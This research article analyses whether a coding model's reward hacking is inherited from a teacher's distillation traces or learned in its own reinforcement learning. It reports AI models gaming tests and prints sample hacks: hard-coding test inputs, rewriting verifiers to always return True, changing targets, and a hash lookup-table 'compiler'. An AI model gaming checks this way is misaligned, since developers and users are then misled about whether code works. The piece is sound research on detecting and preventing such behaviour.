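# Telling Inherited Reward Hacking from Hacking Learned in a Student Model's Own Reinforcement Learning

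## Background: distillation, reinforcement learning and test special-casing

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high score on an automatic check without doing the task the check is meant to measure. In programming, the check is usually a test suite, which runs the submitted program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected results. A language model can pass these tests without solving the problem, either by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers or by rewriting the tests.

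Many coding models go through two kinds of training that could each instil this habit. Developers first train them to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, then train them on their own attempts, using test results as the reward. If the finished model cheats, it may have learned to do so from the stronger model's solutions, from its own attempts, or from earlier training. Telling these sources apart requires some knowledge of how each stage works and how researchers decide whether a program counts as cheating.

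### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text and code. Public code contains stubs and hard-coded return values as well as real implementations, so even before anyone trains it on programming problems, a model is probably somewhat familiar with ways to pass a test without solving the problem.

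Next comes distillation. A stronger model, the teacher, works through a set of problems, and the developers record each solution as a teacher trace: the reasoning, the code and any use of tools. They then train the smaller model, the student, to reproduce these traces by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a problem x and a trace with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, SFT adjusts the student's parameters θ to lower the loss

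L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The distillation loss falls as the student gives more probability to whatever the teacher wrote. It doesn't depend on whether the code is correct, so a line that recognises a test input counts as much as a line of a sorting algorithm.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The student writes its own solutions, a program runs the tests on each, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score well. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the student makes several attempts (rollouts) at the same problem, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the group's average. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and seven of eight rollouts fail while one passes by a trick, the average reward is 1/8. The trick's reward is 7/8 above the average and each failure's is 1/8 below, so the update pushes the student towards the trick. If all eight had failed,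 every reward would have equalled the average and the student would have learned nothing from the problem. RL of this kind can only strengthen a hack that the student already produces occasionally, which is one reason to examine the previous stage closely.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that makes the sequence easy to study. It uses the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The student receives a puzzle file and a test file and may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns True. The true reward is 1 only if the student's expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A reward hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The researchers used the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting in RL, and kept the true reward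 for measurement.

### Special-casing and tampering

One of the models in that study, Qwen3-8B, wrote a good specimen of a hack after its RL. The problem comes from HumanEval, a public set of short Python exercises. The function should go through a list of integers, square each entry whose position is a multiple of 3, cube each entry whose position is a multiple of 4 but not of 3, leave the rest alone, and return the sum. Positions start at 0. A correct version looks like this:

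```python
def sum_squares(lst):
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(lst):
        if i % 3 == 0:
            total += x ** 2
        elif i % 4 == 0:
            total += x ** 3
        else:
            total += x
    return total
```

The model saw two tests, which expect 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]. Its answer, slightly shortened, was:

```python
def sum_squares(lst):
    if lst == [1, 2, 3]:
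        return 6
    if lst == [1, 4, 9]:
        return 14
    return 0
```

Both functions pass. For [2, 2], the first correctly returns 6, while the second returns 0. The second function is an example of test special-casing, which means writing code for the known test inputs instead of the general problem. A third program, `return sum(lst)`, also passes both tests, because the one entry it should have squared is 1 in each list. It is wrong too, but someone who misread the problem could write it in good faith. Programs like this cause much of the difficulty in counting hacks.

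Test tampering means changing the tests, the checker or the problem definition instead of solving the problem. In Countdown-Code, a model can replace the verification function with one that always returns True. It can also change the target number. One model that could not reach 57 changed the target to 175, the value of its expression.

Some tricks are harder to classify as special-casing or test tampering. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports models that wrapped a return value in a class that compares equal to any string, and others that counted calls to a function so that the same input could give two different answers. Neither trick edits a test file. Counting calls is close to special-casing, while the wrapper is in effect tampering because it disables the comparison the checker relies on.

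Some programs are neither proper solutions nor clear reward hacks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes "heuristic solutions", such as a program that solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for all large ones. It classes these as undesirable but not as reward hacking. A model judge in the study marked 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacks, and 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included.

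### What outcome filtering keeps

Teacher models make mistakes, so developers commonly filter their traces before SFT by running the tests and keeping only the traces that pass. This outcome filtering removes honest failures but not successful hacks, because those also pass the tests.

Filtering raises the contamination rate, which is the share of traces that contain a hack. Suppose a teacher produces 1,000 traces, of which 500 are correct, 480 are honest failures and 20 are hacks. The filter removes only the honest failures, leaving 520 traces, so the contamination rate rises from 2% to 3.8%. The effect is stronger on harder problems because fewer honest solutions pass the filter. The o4-mini traces that Khalifa and colleagues used for distillation went through such a filter and still contained hacks.

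A student can learn hacks from the traces it imitates or from its own RL, if hacking rollouts are rewarded. Developers can address an inherited hack by cleaning the distillation data, which doesn't have to mean deleting examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the unwanted examples but put an instruction asking for the unwanted trait before them. The fine-tuned model then showed the trait much less when the instruction was absent. If the student learned the hack in RL, developers need to fix the tests or the reward, for instance by making the test files read-only or penalising detected tampering. Clean traces would not protect a student for long if its tests still rewarded the same hack. Developers who misjudge a hack's origin may waste a training run on the wrong fix.

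Inherited reward hacking is different from "teacher hacking". *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) uses that term for a student's over-fitting to a teacher that imperfectly approximates the true distribution.

### Detecting a hack

Countdown puzzles permit an exact check of the true reward. Ordinary programming problems seldom do, and researchers have to infer hacking from indirect evidence.

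The oldest approach is to hold some tests back, since a special-cased program should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues tried this on 154 hard contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, reserving 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Across three commercial coding agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test and failed a held-out one. Human reviewers classified seven of these as reward hacks, three as heuristic solutions and four as ordinary errors (three slow algorithms and a missed edge case). Three other heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, went undetected because they passed every test, including the held-out ones. But no hard-coded solution to the well-specified problems passed the held-out tests, so these tests are a reasonable first filter for blatant cases.

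*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to large programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Each has visible tests that exercise one feature at a time and held-out tests that combine features. The measure is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. One coding agent, asked for a C compiler, delivered a 2,900-line lookup table that identified each test program by its hash and emitted a stored output. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier candidate from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure dropped it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

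Such exploits were rare, however. Among the programs the researchers classified, a much more common cause of the gap was that features didn't work together. One SQL database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its handlers for separate commands did not share state. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but treating it as a hack rate would greatly overestimate how often models hack. Their held-out tests are also more demanding than the visible ones, so a weak model and a cheating model can show the same gap.

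A program can pass a benchmark's full test suite and still be wrong. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 4,487 submissions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and had a model write new tests for each, aimed at requirements in the task description that the submission seemed to neglect. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it. Of the submissions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one such test. The share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which contributed only 28 submissions. The failures include both hacks and plain oversights, so these figures don't bound the rate of either. They show how much wrong code a fixed test suite can let through, whether the suite is used as a benchmark, a filter for teacher traces or an RL reward.

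Researchers can avoid confusing bugs with hacks by using deliberately wrong tests, which a model can't pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the written specification, either by changing one expected value or by adding an assertion that conflicts with an existing one. They told the models to follow the specification over the tests and not to modify the tests, so any pass counted as a cheat. With one value changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

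These rates depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting assertions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Gabor and colleagues also object that many of the recorded cheats corrected a test that was wrong, which a user might welcome even though it broke the instructions. In their own results, the agent Codex hard-coded answers on four of nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid solutions, but on only one of 145 ordinary problems, so such rates may not carry over to ordinary problems.

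Model judges read the submitted code, and sometimes the whole transcript, and decide whether the submission is a hack. They worked well in EvilGenie, where GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the well-specified problems and missed no known hack. But the comparison included only twelve positive cases. Human reviewers also checked only the flagged submissions and a sample of the rest, so a hack that no detector flagged would not be counted as a miss unless it was in the sample.

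Judges detect cheating less reliably in larger programs. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheats on their LiveCodeBench tasks and 42–65% on their SWE-bench tasks. For some of the missed cheats, the judge accepted a plausible excuse, such as backward compatibility. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested judges on 517 long transcripts, which were synthetic but checked by engineers. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Macro F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, so these scores are not shares of hacks caught. All these judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

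A judge also needs a threshold. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses scores from 0 to 10 and sets the threshold separately for each judge and each environment, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Even with this careful approach, 5% is a lot when hacks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are hacks and the judge catches nine, it will also flag about 50 honest attempts, and the raw count will put the hack rate near 6% when the true rate is 1%. Errors of this size matter when comparing a model that hardly hacks with one that hacks a little.

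Code-pattern detectors need fewer resources. They search a program for signs such as literal values copied from the visible tests, and they would catch the `sum_squares` hack above. A search for test inputs would miss the lookup-table compiler, which stored hashes in place of the test programs. It would also miss another example from Khalifa and colleagues, a function for the largest divisor of a number that always returns 1 because both visible tests expect 1. Pattern searches can also raise false alarms. One submission in EvilGenie computed its answers correctly, then compared them with known values just to print the number of decimals the tests required. A pattern search would flag it, as GPT-5 did when used as a judge.

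File comparison checks whether the tests or the problem definition changed during the attempt. In Countdown-Code every hack involves such a change, so the comparison finds them all. Elsewhere it detects tampering but not special-casing. A detected change is also not necessarily a hack. In several EvilGenie runs, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script after a correct solution had passed, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to training in cleaning up temporary files.

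### The choice of denominator

A hack rate depends on its denominator. On HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues divide the number of confirmed hacks by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. They argue that if the denominator included all attempts, a model that fails every test would score zero and look honest, even though its results would be no evidence either way.

The choice of denominator can change the rate considerably. In EvilGenie, 4.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and these cases made up 8.7% of the submissions that passed the visible tests. A third of these cases were not hacks. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. Kimi K2.5 hacked in 20.8% of all runs, but in 46.8% of the judged runs that logged at least one experiment. More than half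 of its judged runs logged none.

Counting only passing solutions leaves out hacks that fail. Gabor and colleagues found some of these, in which Claude Code hard-coded a few test cases but still failed others that it could see. Counting only passes can also make comparisons across training stages misleading, because RL changes how many honest solutions pass. Suppose a student makes 100 attempts before RL and 100 after, and all its hacks pass. Before RL, ten attempts pass and five of them are hacks. After RL, 60 pass and 15 of them are hacks. Hacking has tripled from 5% to 15% of all attempts, but halved from 50% to 25% of passing attempts. Readers can work out both percentages if a study reports the numbers of attempts, passes and hacks.

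## What it means to say a hack was inherited or learned

A student inherited its hacking if it would have hacked less after different distillation data, and learned it in RL if it would have hacked less after different RL. Both claims are about models that the developers usually never trained, so the most direct way to check them is to train those models and compare hack rates. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the effect of a training stage as the difference in behaviour between the finished model and one whose training skipped the stage. *GUDA* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of training examples for image generators, such as all the pictures in one artistic style.

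Comparing a student's hack rates with and without distillation can't show which of its hacks depended on distillation. If a student hacks in 60% of its attempts and would have hacked in 2% without distillation, most of its hacks depended on it, but any particular one might have happened anyway.

### Four models instead of two

To separate two possible causes, researchers need four models, one for each combination of the two. Let d be 1 if the student trains on distillation data that contain hacks, and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be 1 if the student goes through RL on exploitable tests, and 0 if it doesn't. H(d, r) is the resulting model's hack rate, measured here as a share of all its attempts. The four models should start from the same pretrained model and be evaluated on the same problems with the same hack detector. The evaluation must leave the loophole open for all of them, because otherwise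 a model that hacks whenever it can would look like one that doesn't hack.

Three quantities follow:

Distillation effect alone = H(1,0) − H(0,0)

RL effect alone = H(0,1) − H(0,0)

Interaction = H(1,1) − H(1,0) − H(0,1) + H(0,0)

The interaction is what remains of the total rise, H(1,1) − H(0,0), after subtracting the two separate effects. Here is an invented example:

| | No RL | RL on exploitable tests |
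|---|---|---|
| No hacks from a teacher | 1% | 2% |
| Hacks in the distillation data | 3% | 60% |

Distillation alone adds 2 percentage points and RL alone adds 1. The interaction is 60 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 56 points, so nearly all of the 59-point rise appears only when both causes are present. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which resisted hacking under RL alone and hardly hacked after distillation, but hacked more than 96% of the time after both.

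In the invented example, the hacking rate would be 2% without the teacher's hacks and 3% without RL, so a developer could nearly eliminate the hacking by removing either one. Calling the hacking simply inherited or simply learned would therefore be misleading.

Zhang and colleagues define a stage's effect as the drop in the rate when only that stage is removed from the finished model's training. In the example, the effect is 60 − 2 = 58 points for distillation and 60 − 3 = 57 for RL. These add up to 115 points, although the rate rose by only 59, because each figure includes the whole interaction between the stages. Each figure correctly gives how much dropping that stage would lower the rate, but the two can't be read as shares of the blame.

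The same problem affects attempts to avoid retraining. Zhang and colleagues estimate a stage's effect by adding up first-order estimates for its individual training steps. On three classification tasks, with three stages each, the estimates correlated with the results of actual retraining at between 0.55 and 0.98. But the sum has no term for interactions between stages. Even if it estimated the two stages' separate effects exactly, at 58 and 57 points, it would predict that dropping both lowers the hack rate by 115 points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that first-order estimates may be insufficient when higher-order effects are significant. Their bound on the error also grows exponentially with the number of training steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, so it may be too loose to help in judging distillation if a long RL run follows.

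An interaction can also be negative. Suppose either cause alone raises the hack rate from the same 1% start to 90%, and both together raise it to 95%. The interaction is then 95 − 90 − 90 + 1 = −84 points. Dropping only distillation or only RL lowers the rate by 5 points, so a developer who tries just one of these might conclude that the dropped stage hardly matters, even though dropping both would lower the rate by 94 points.

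Whether there is a small interaction can depend on whether rates are compared as differences or as ratios. If the fourth model in the table had hacked in 6% of attempts, the formula would give an interaction of 2 points. But distillation alone tripled the 1% starting rate and RL alone doubled it, and 1% × 3 × 2 is exactly 6%, so in ratios there would be no interaction. At 60%, there is an interaction on either scale.

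Each H should also be an average over several training runs, since *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that hacking took over at different steps in repeated runs of the same recipe. The interaction combines four such averages, so its standard error is twice that of a single average if the runs vary equally in all four conditions. An average of 60% might mean that hacking took over completely in six runs out of ten and never started in the other four, so it is better to publish the individual runs as well.

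### Splitting the blame

People who want a single number for each cause can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. In the first example, distillation contributes 2 points if added first and 58 if added second, an average of 30. RL contributes 1 point if added first and 57 if added second, an average of 29. The two shares add up to the full 59 points, and each equals the cause's separate effect plus half the interaction.

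The split doesn't show whether the two causes acted independently or only together. Take a second invented student, with hack rates of 1% with neither cause, 31% with distillation only, 30% with RL only and 60% with both. Its Shapley shares are also 30 and 29, but its interaction is zero, so each cause added about half of the hacking independently. Removing the teacher's hacks would lower this student's rate from 60% to 30%. It would lower the first student's rate from 60% to 2%, because that student's hacking required both causes. A study that reports Shapley shares should therefore also report the four rates.

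### How a rare hack becomes a common one

Large interactions are plausible because RL can strengthen only hacks that the student already produces, and GRPO does not strengthen all of those. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when every rollout in a group passes, or every one fails, each rollout's advantage (its reward relative to the group) is exactly zero. So if a hack and seven honest solutions all pass, GRPO does not reinforce the hack. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the KL term, which some versions of GRPO include to keep the model close to a reference model, can still change the model when all rewards are equal. However, this term doesn't favour rollouts that passed the tests.

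Uniform groups also weaken the updates from other groups, because the loss is averaged over the whole batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that if half the rollouts in a batch have zero advantage, the gradient is half what it would be without them.

How strongly GRPO reinforces a hack depends on the other rollouts in its group. A hack among seven failures scores 7/8 above the group average, but one among six honest solutions and a single failure scores only 1/8 above. (Many implementations then divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their order.) GRPO therefore reinforces hacks most on problems the student can rarely solve.

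An experiment in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI training company Prime Intellect, is consistent with this. A small Llama model had to write short texts that met a list of requirements, and a hidden part of the reward went to any text containing the word "silver". When the model earned the visible reward only by meeting every requirement at once, it almost never did so, and the hidden reward reached 50% after 38 steps. When the visible reward was the average over the requirements, the model could improve gradually, and the hidden reward took 58 steps to reach 50%.

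Before any of this can happen, the student has to produce the hack at least once. Let p be the probability that a rollout contains a hack, and suppose the rollouts are independent. The chance of at least one hack among n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rollout has probability p of containing the hack, the chance that a batch of 256 rollouts contains at least one is about 92% when p is 1% and about 0.26% when p is 0.001%. If distillation raises p from 0.001% to 1%, someone who tested the student before RL would find about 10 hacks in 1,000 attempts and might dismiss them. But nearly every RL batch would contain a hack, while a student without the teacher's hacks could go hundreds of batches without producing one. A distillation effect of one percentage point can therefore lead to an interaction of more than fifty points.

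A low p delays hacking but does not necessarily prevent it. Over 1,000 batches of 256, a hack with a probability of 0.001% again has a 92% chance of appearing at least once. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using one particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of the stories at first and passed 50% after 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, or about one appearance every five steps at 128 stories per step, and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

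Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. That goes further than the data, since 0.16% is 160 times the lower probability in the calculation above, and a model is much more likely to produce a single word by chance than a working exploit. The formula also treats p as constant, but p can fall during RL as honest solutions become more common. Nor does sampling a hack once guarantee that it takes over, because the other samples in its group may pass too, or the update may be too small to matter.

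The interaction in the two-by-two design depends on when the researchers stop training. Suppose the RL runs in the first example continue for ten times as long, and the student without the teacher's hacks also discovers the exploit and reaches 60%. If the other rates stay as they were, the interaction is now 60 − 3 − 60 + 1 = −2 points. Distillation then affects only how early the RL-trained models began hacking, not their final rate. Two studies of the same model could thus reach opposite conclusions because one stopped at step 200 and the other at step 2,000, so a value of H means little unless the number of RL steps is reported with it.

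### The third source: pretraining

If a student hacks without ever having seen a teacher's hack, the habit or parts of it may come from pretraining. H(0,0) gives a first indication of this. It is 1% in the invented example, and neither the distillation data nor the exploitable tests can have caused those hacks. H(0,1) can reveal more, because RL may amplify hacks that were too rare to show up in H(0,0). The "RL effect alone" in the formulas is therefore the effect of RL on what the student learned in pretraining.

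Much of the research on reasoning supports this reading. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that the effect of RL is closely tied to what the base model has already learned. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a common piece of evidence for this. The RL-trained model does better when each model gets a few attempts at a problem, but the base model often catches up when both get a great many. It also warns that a model given enough attempts will sometimes reach a correct answer by accident, particularly when few answers are possible. RL may also do more than select, since *Select and Improve* mentions an experiment on synthetic maths problems in which RL combined existing skills into new ones. A student could similarly assemble a new exploit from familiar pieces of code, and whether to credit pretraining or RL would then be partly a matter of taste.

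A low H(0,0) does not rule out pretraining as a cause of hacking. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the pretraining data by mixing two collections of maths problems whose solutions differ in style. Doubling the amount of one collection had little effect on the styles the model produced before RL. During RL, however, the model with the larger amount switched almost entirely to that collection's style, and its accuracy fell. The experiment wasn't about hacking, but it suggests that two pretrained models could have the same H(0,0) and very different values of H(0,1).

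To measure the contribution of pretraining properly, researchers would have to vary it as a third factor. That would require eight conditions instead of four and at least two pretraining runs, which is feasible for small models but very expensive for large ones. A cheaper option is to repeat the two-by-two design on several existing models. If the results differ, something in the models' earlier training matters, though the comparison can't identify what. Many experiments also start with a released model that has already been instruction-tuned. Its H(0,0) then reflects that tuning as well as pretraining, and the tuning may have used another model's outputs.

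### What "without" means

Researchers can set up the conditions "without distillation" and "without RL" in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that, when tracing any behaviour to training data, an example's influence is defined only once one specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to the data, and the training process that follows the change. In a simple image classifier for which they could compute the effects exactly, removing examples and giving them more weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered most, so estimation error could not explain the difference. Two studies can therefore disagree about the source of a hack and both be right, because they made different comparisons.

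For reward hacking, the behaviour is measured as the hack rate, with its denominator. The training process needs more thought than in ordinary supervised training, because in RL the student generates its own training data. Researchers who remove the distillation stage have to let the undistilled student generate new rollouts. If they replayed the distilled student's rollouts, they would train the undistilled student on the hacks they meant to keep from it.

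The main options for the change itself are these:

| Comparison | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher data | The hacks disappear, along with everything else the teacher taught | Would the student hack if the developers had skipped distillation? |
| Same data, hacks removed | The hacks disappear, along with the problems they answered | Did the known hacks in the data matter? |
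| Same prompts, clean teacher | Every answer changes, but the problems stay | Did the choice of teacher matter? |
| No RL | The whole RL stage disappears | What did the student do before RL? |
| RL with the loophole closed | The student still trains on its own attempts, but the hack earns nothing | Did rewarding the hack matter, as opposed to RL in general? |

The simplest comparison is with a student trained without any teacher data, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Besides any hacks, distillation teaches the student to solve problems honestly and to format its answers. An undistilled student therefore fails more often, and because GRPO gives a hack the largest advantage when the other rollouts in its group fail, RL may push this student harder towards any hack it finds. The student may also be too weak a programmer to write the hack at all. In either case, its hack rate can differ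 from the distilled student's for reasons unrelated to the hacks in the teacher's traces.

Removing only the hacks keeps most of the honest teaching, but it also changes the dataset in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that their teacher, o4-mini, sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution, so deleting its hacks probably also deletes some of the hardest problems. Deletion also makes the dataset smaller, though only slightly at a contamination rate of 1.2%. In another experiment, they kept the size fixed at 2,000 traces and replaced clean traces with hacks to reach contamination rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. That design compares different amounts of hacking, but it provides less evidence about what would happen with none. The number of clean traces also still varies, from 1,900 at 5% contamination to 1,600 at 20%.

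Having a clean teacher answer the same prompts avoids deliberately deleting the hard problems. But if the clean teacher fails those problems, outcome filtering will delete them anyway. A different teacher also has a different style and different skills, which might affect how the student behaves in RL. Rerunning the original teacher with read-only tests would change less, at least for hacks that involve tampering.

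The two versions of "without RL" can give very different figures, because RL on sound tests may reduce hacking. Imagine a student that hacks in 40% of attempts after distillation, in 5% if it then undergoes RL with the loophole closed, and in 60% if it undergoes RL with the loophole open. RL with the loophole open added 20 percentage points compared with no RL, and 55 compared with RL on sound tests. A developer would want the first figure when deciding whether to run RL on the existing tests at all, and the second when deciding whether to spend a month repairing them.

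## Experiments that change the distillation data and then run RL

In their Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues changed a student's distillation data, ran the same RL on each version, and compared the results.

### The Countdown-Code setup

The puzzle file has an empty variable, `expr`, for the answer. The test file checks whether the expression uses every number exactly once, contains only arithmetic, and comes to within 0.00001 of the target. The proxy reward depends on the student's edited test, while the true reward depends on the original numbers and target. In one recorded hack, the student made the test always return True and left `expr` as an empty string.

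The prompt tells the student that it will earn a reward only if the test passes, and asks for edited versions of both files. It doesn't forbid changes to the test, so a student that rewrites the test goes against the evident purpose of the task but breaks no explicit rule.

The teacher was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It produced about 16,000 traces, each with a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Outcome filtering left 15,599 traces, of which about 1.2% (roughly 190) were hacks, though nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. The students trained on the filtered set for five epochs, so they saw each hack five times.

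For RL, Khalifa and colleagues used GRPO on puzzles that were not in the distillation data, with eight rollouts per puzzle and a batch size of 32. If the batch size counts puzzles, as it usually does, each step used 256 rollouts. Each run lasted a few hundred steps.

### RL with and without the teacher's traces

Khalifa and colleagues first ran the RL directly on eight released models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was hacking in about 60% of its attempts by the end. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was open throughout.

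They then distilled the models that had resisted and repeated the RL. All the distilled models started RL with a hack rate near zero. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's final rate was 96.3% when it always chose the most probable next token and 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. The sampled rate better reflects its behaviour in RL, where rollouts have to vary.

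The paper says the distilled models learned to exploit the tests within 100 steps, but its detailed results are more mixed. The Qwen3 models took longer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The hacking rates of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training might explain Llama's resistance, but they didn't test this. A small number of hacks in the distillation data was evidently not enough to make every student hack.

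In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as hacking rose, because these students stopped solving some puzzles they had been able to solve. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which hacked without any distillation, hacking began when the true reward stopped improving.

### Removing the hacks, and adding more

Distillation also taught the students a style of reasoning and many honest solutions, and one of these, rather than the hacks, might have made them more likely to hack in RL. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the filtered traces, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they compared.

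So removing about 190 of the 15,599 traces turned a student that hacked nearly all the time into one that hardly ever did. The honest traces alone did not cause the hacking. Deleting hacks may also delete some of the hardest problems (see the previous section), so a stricter control would instead delete honest solutions to equally hard problems. But losing 1.2% of the problems is unlikely to have such a large effect by itself.

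Khalifa and colleagues also tried their 2,000-trace sets, with contamination rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, on three models with 3 billion parameters each. These were the approximate hack rates at the end of RL:

| Student | 5% hacks | 10% and 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking rose most slowly with 5% contamination. For Llama-3.2-3B, the amount of contamination changed only how fast hacking rose, while for the two Qwen models it also changed the level at which hacking settled. This dose-response pattern is further evidence that the teacher's hacks matter. One small flaw is that the 20% set needed 400 hacks, about twice as many as the filtered traces contained, so the researchers must have repeated some or obtained more. If they repeated some, that set had less variety as well as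 more hacking.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B trained on about 190 hacks among 15,599 traces and stayed below 20%. When it trained on only 100 hacks among 2,000 traces, it reached about 80%, so the number of hacks can't be what decides the outcome. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that small models need a high concentration of hacks, and contrast this with Souly and colleagues' (2025) finding that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size. But the smaller set also contained far fewer honest solutions. A student trained on fewer honest solutions fails more puzzles, and GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when the other rollouts fail. The data don't show whether this or the concentration itself explains the difference.

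More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B seems to hack less when distillation precedes RL. RL alone had raised the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, apparently the same model, to about 60%. After distillation on traces that included 5% hacks, the rate settled near 19%, and even with 20% hacks it stayed at or below about 52%. These figures come from different evaluations, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, they suggest that distillation can protect a student that would otherwise discover a hack on its own, presumably because the honest traces teach it to solve more puzzles. Distilling from a teacher that sometimes cheats could then reduce hacking overall, even though the hacks in the data increase it.

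### Which cells of the design are filled

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these experiments fill all four cells of the two-by-two design and add a row for clean distillation:

| Distillation data | Before RL | After RL on exploitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Traces with 1.2% hacks | Near 0% | 96% (85% when sampling) |
| Same traces, hacks removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The cells before RL are measured at the starting points of the RL runs. Hacking is near zero in three of the four original cells, so almost all of it is an interaction effect, meaning that this student needed both the teacher's hacks and RL that rewarded them.

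Among the other students, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked without a teacher, and Llama-3.1-8B did not hack even with one. For Qwen3-8B, the results with and without distillation resemble those for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Khalifa and colleagues report the clean-distillation run only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The largest gap is the lack of an RL run with the loophole fully closed. Without one, we can't tell how much of the effect in the table came from rewarding the hack and how much from RL in general. An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues partly fills this gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the contaminated traces, then penalised detected hacks in RL. An honest solution received a reward of 1 and a hack received 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Hacking stayed below 20% at every penalty, and the true reward kept improving. Even when a hack received 0.75, RL still favoured honest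 solutions wherever the student could find them. This is good evidence that rewarding hacks as highly as honest solutions was essential to the result.

Two other remedies lowered the hack rate but had worse effects. Khalifa and colleagues told the student during RL not to touch the test. The stricter of two wordings drove the true reward to zero, and the milder one left it near 40%.

### How a rare hack can displace honest solutions

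It isn't obvious why a hack found in about 1% of the traces should win against honest solutions that earn exactly the same reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, analyse an idealised model with separate parameters for every prompt. If two rewarded responses to a prompt have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and V is the total probability of earning the reward, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to

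(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

Training therefore widens the gap between the more common response and the rarer one. If a student solves a puzzle honestly in 30% of attempts and hacks it in 1%, training on that puzzle should make the hack even rarer relative to the honest solution. The hack should grow relative to the honest solution only on puzzles where it is already more common, which are mostly puzzles the student can hardly solve honestly.

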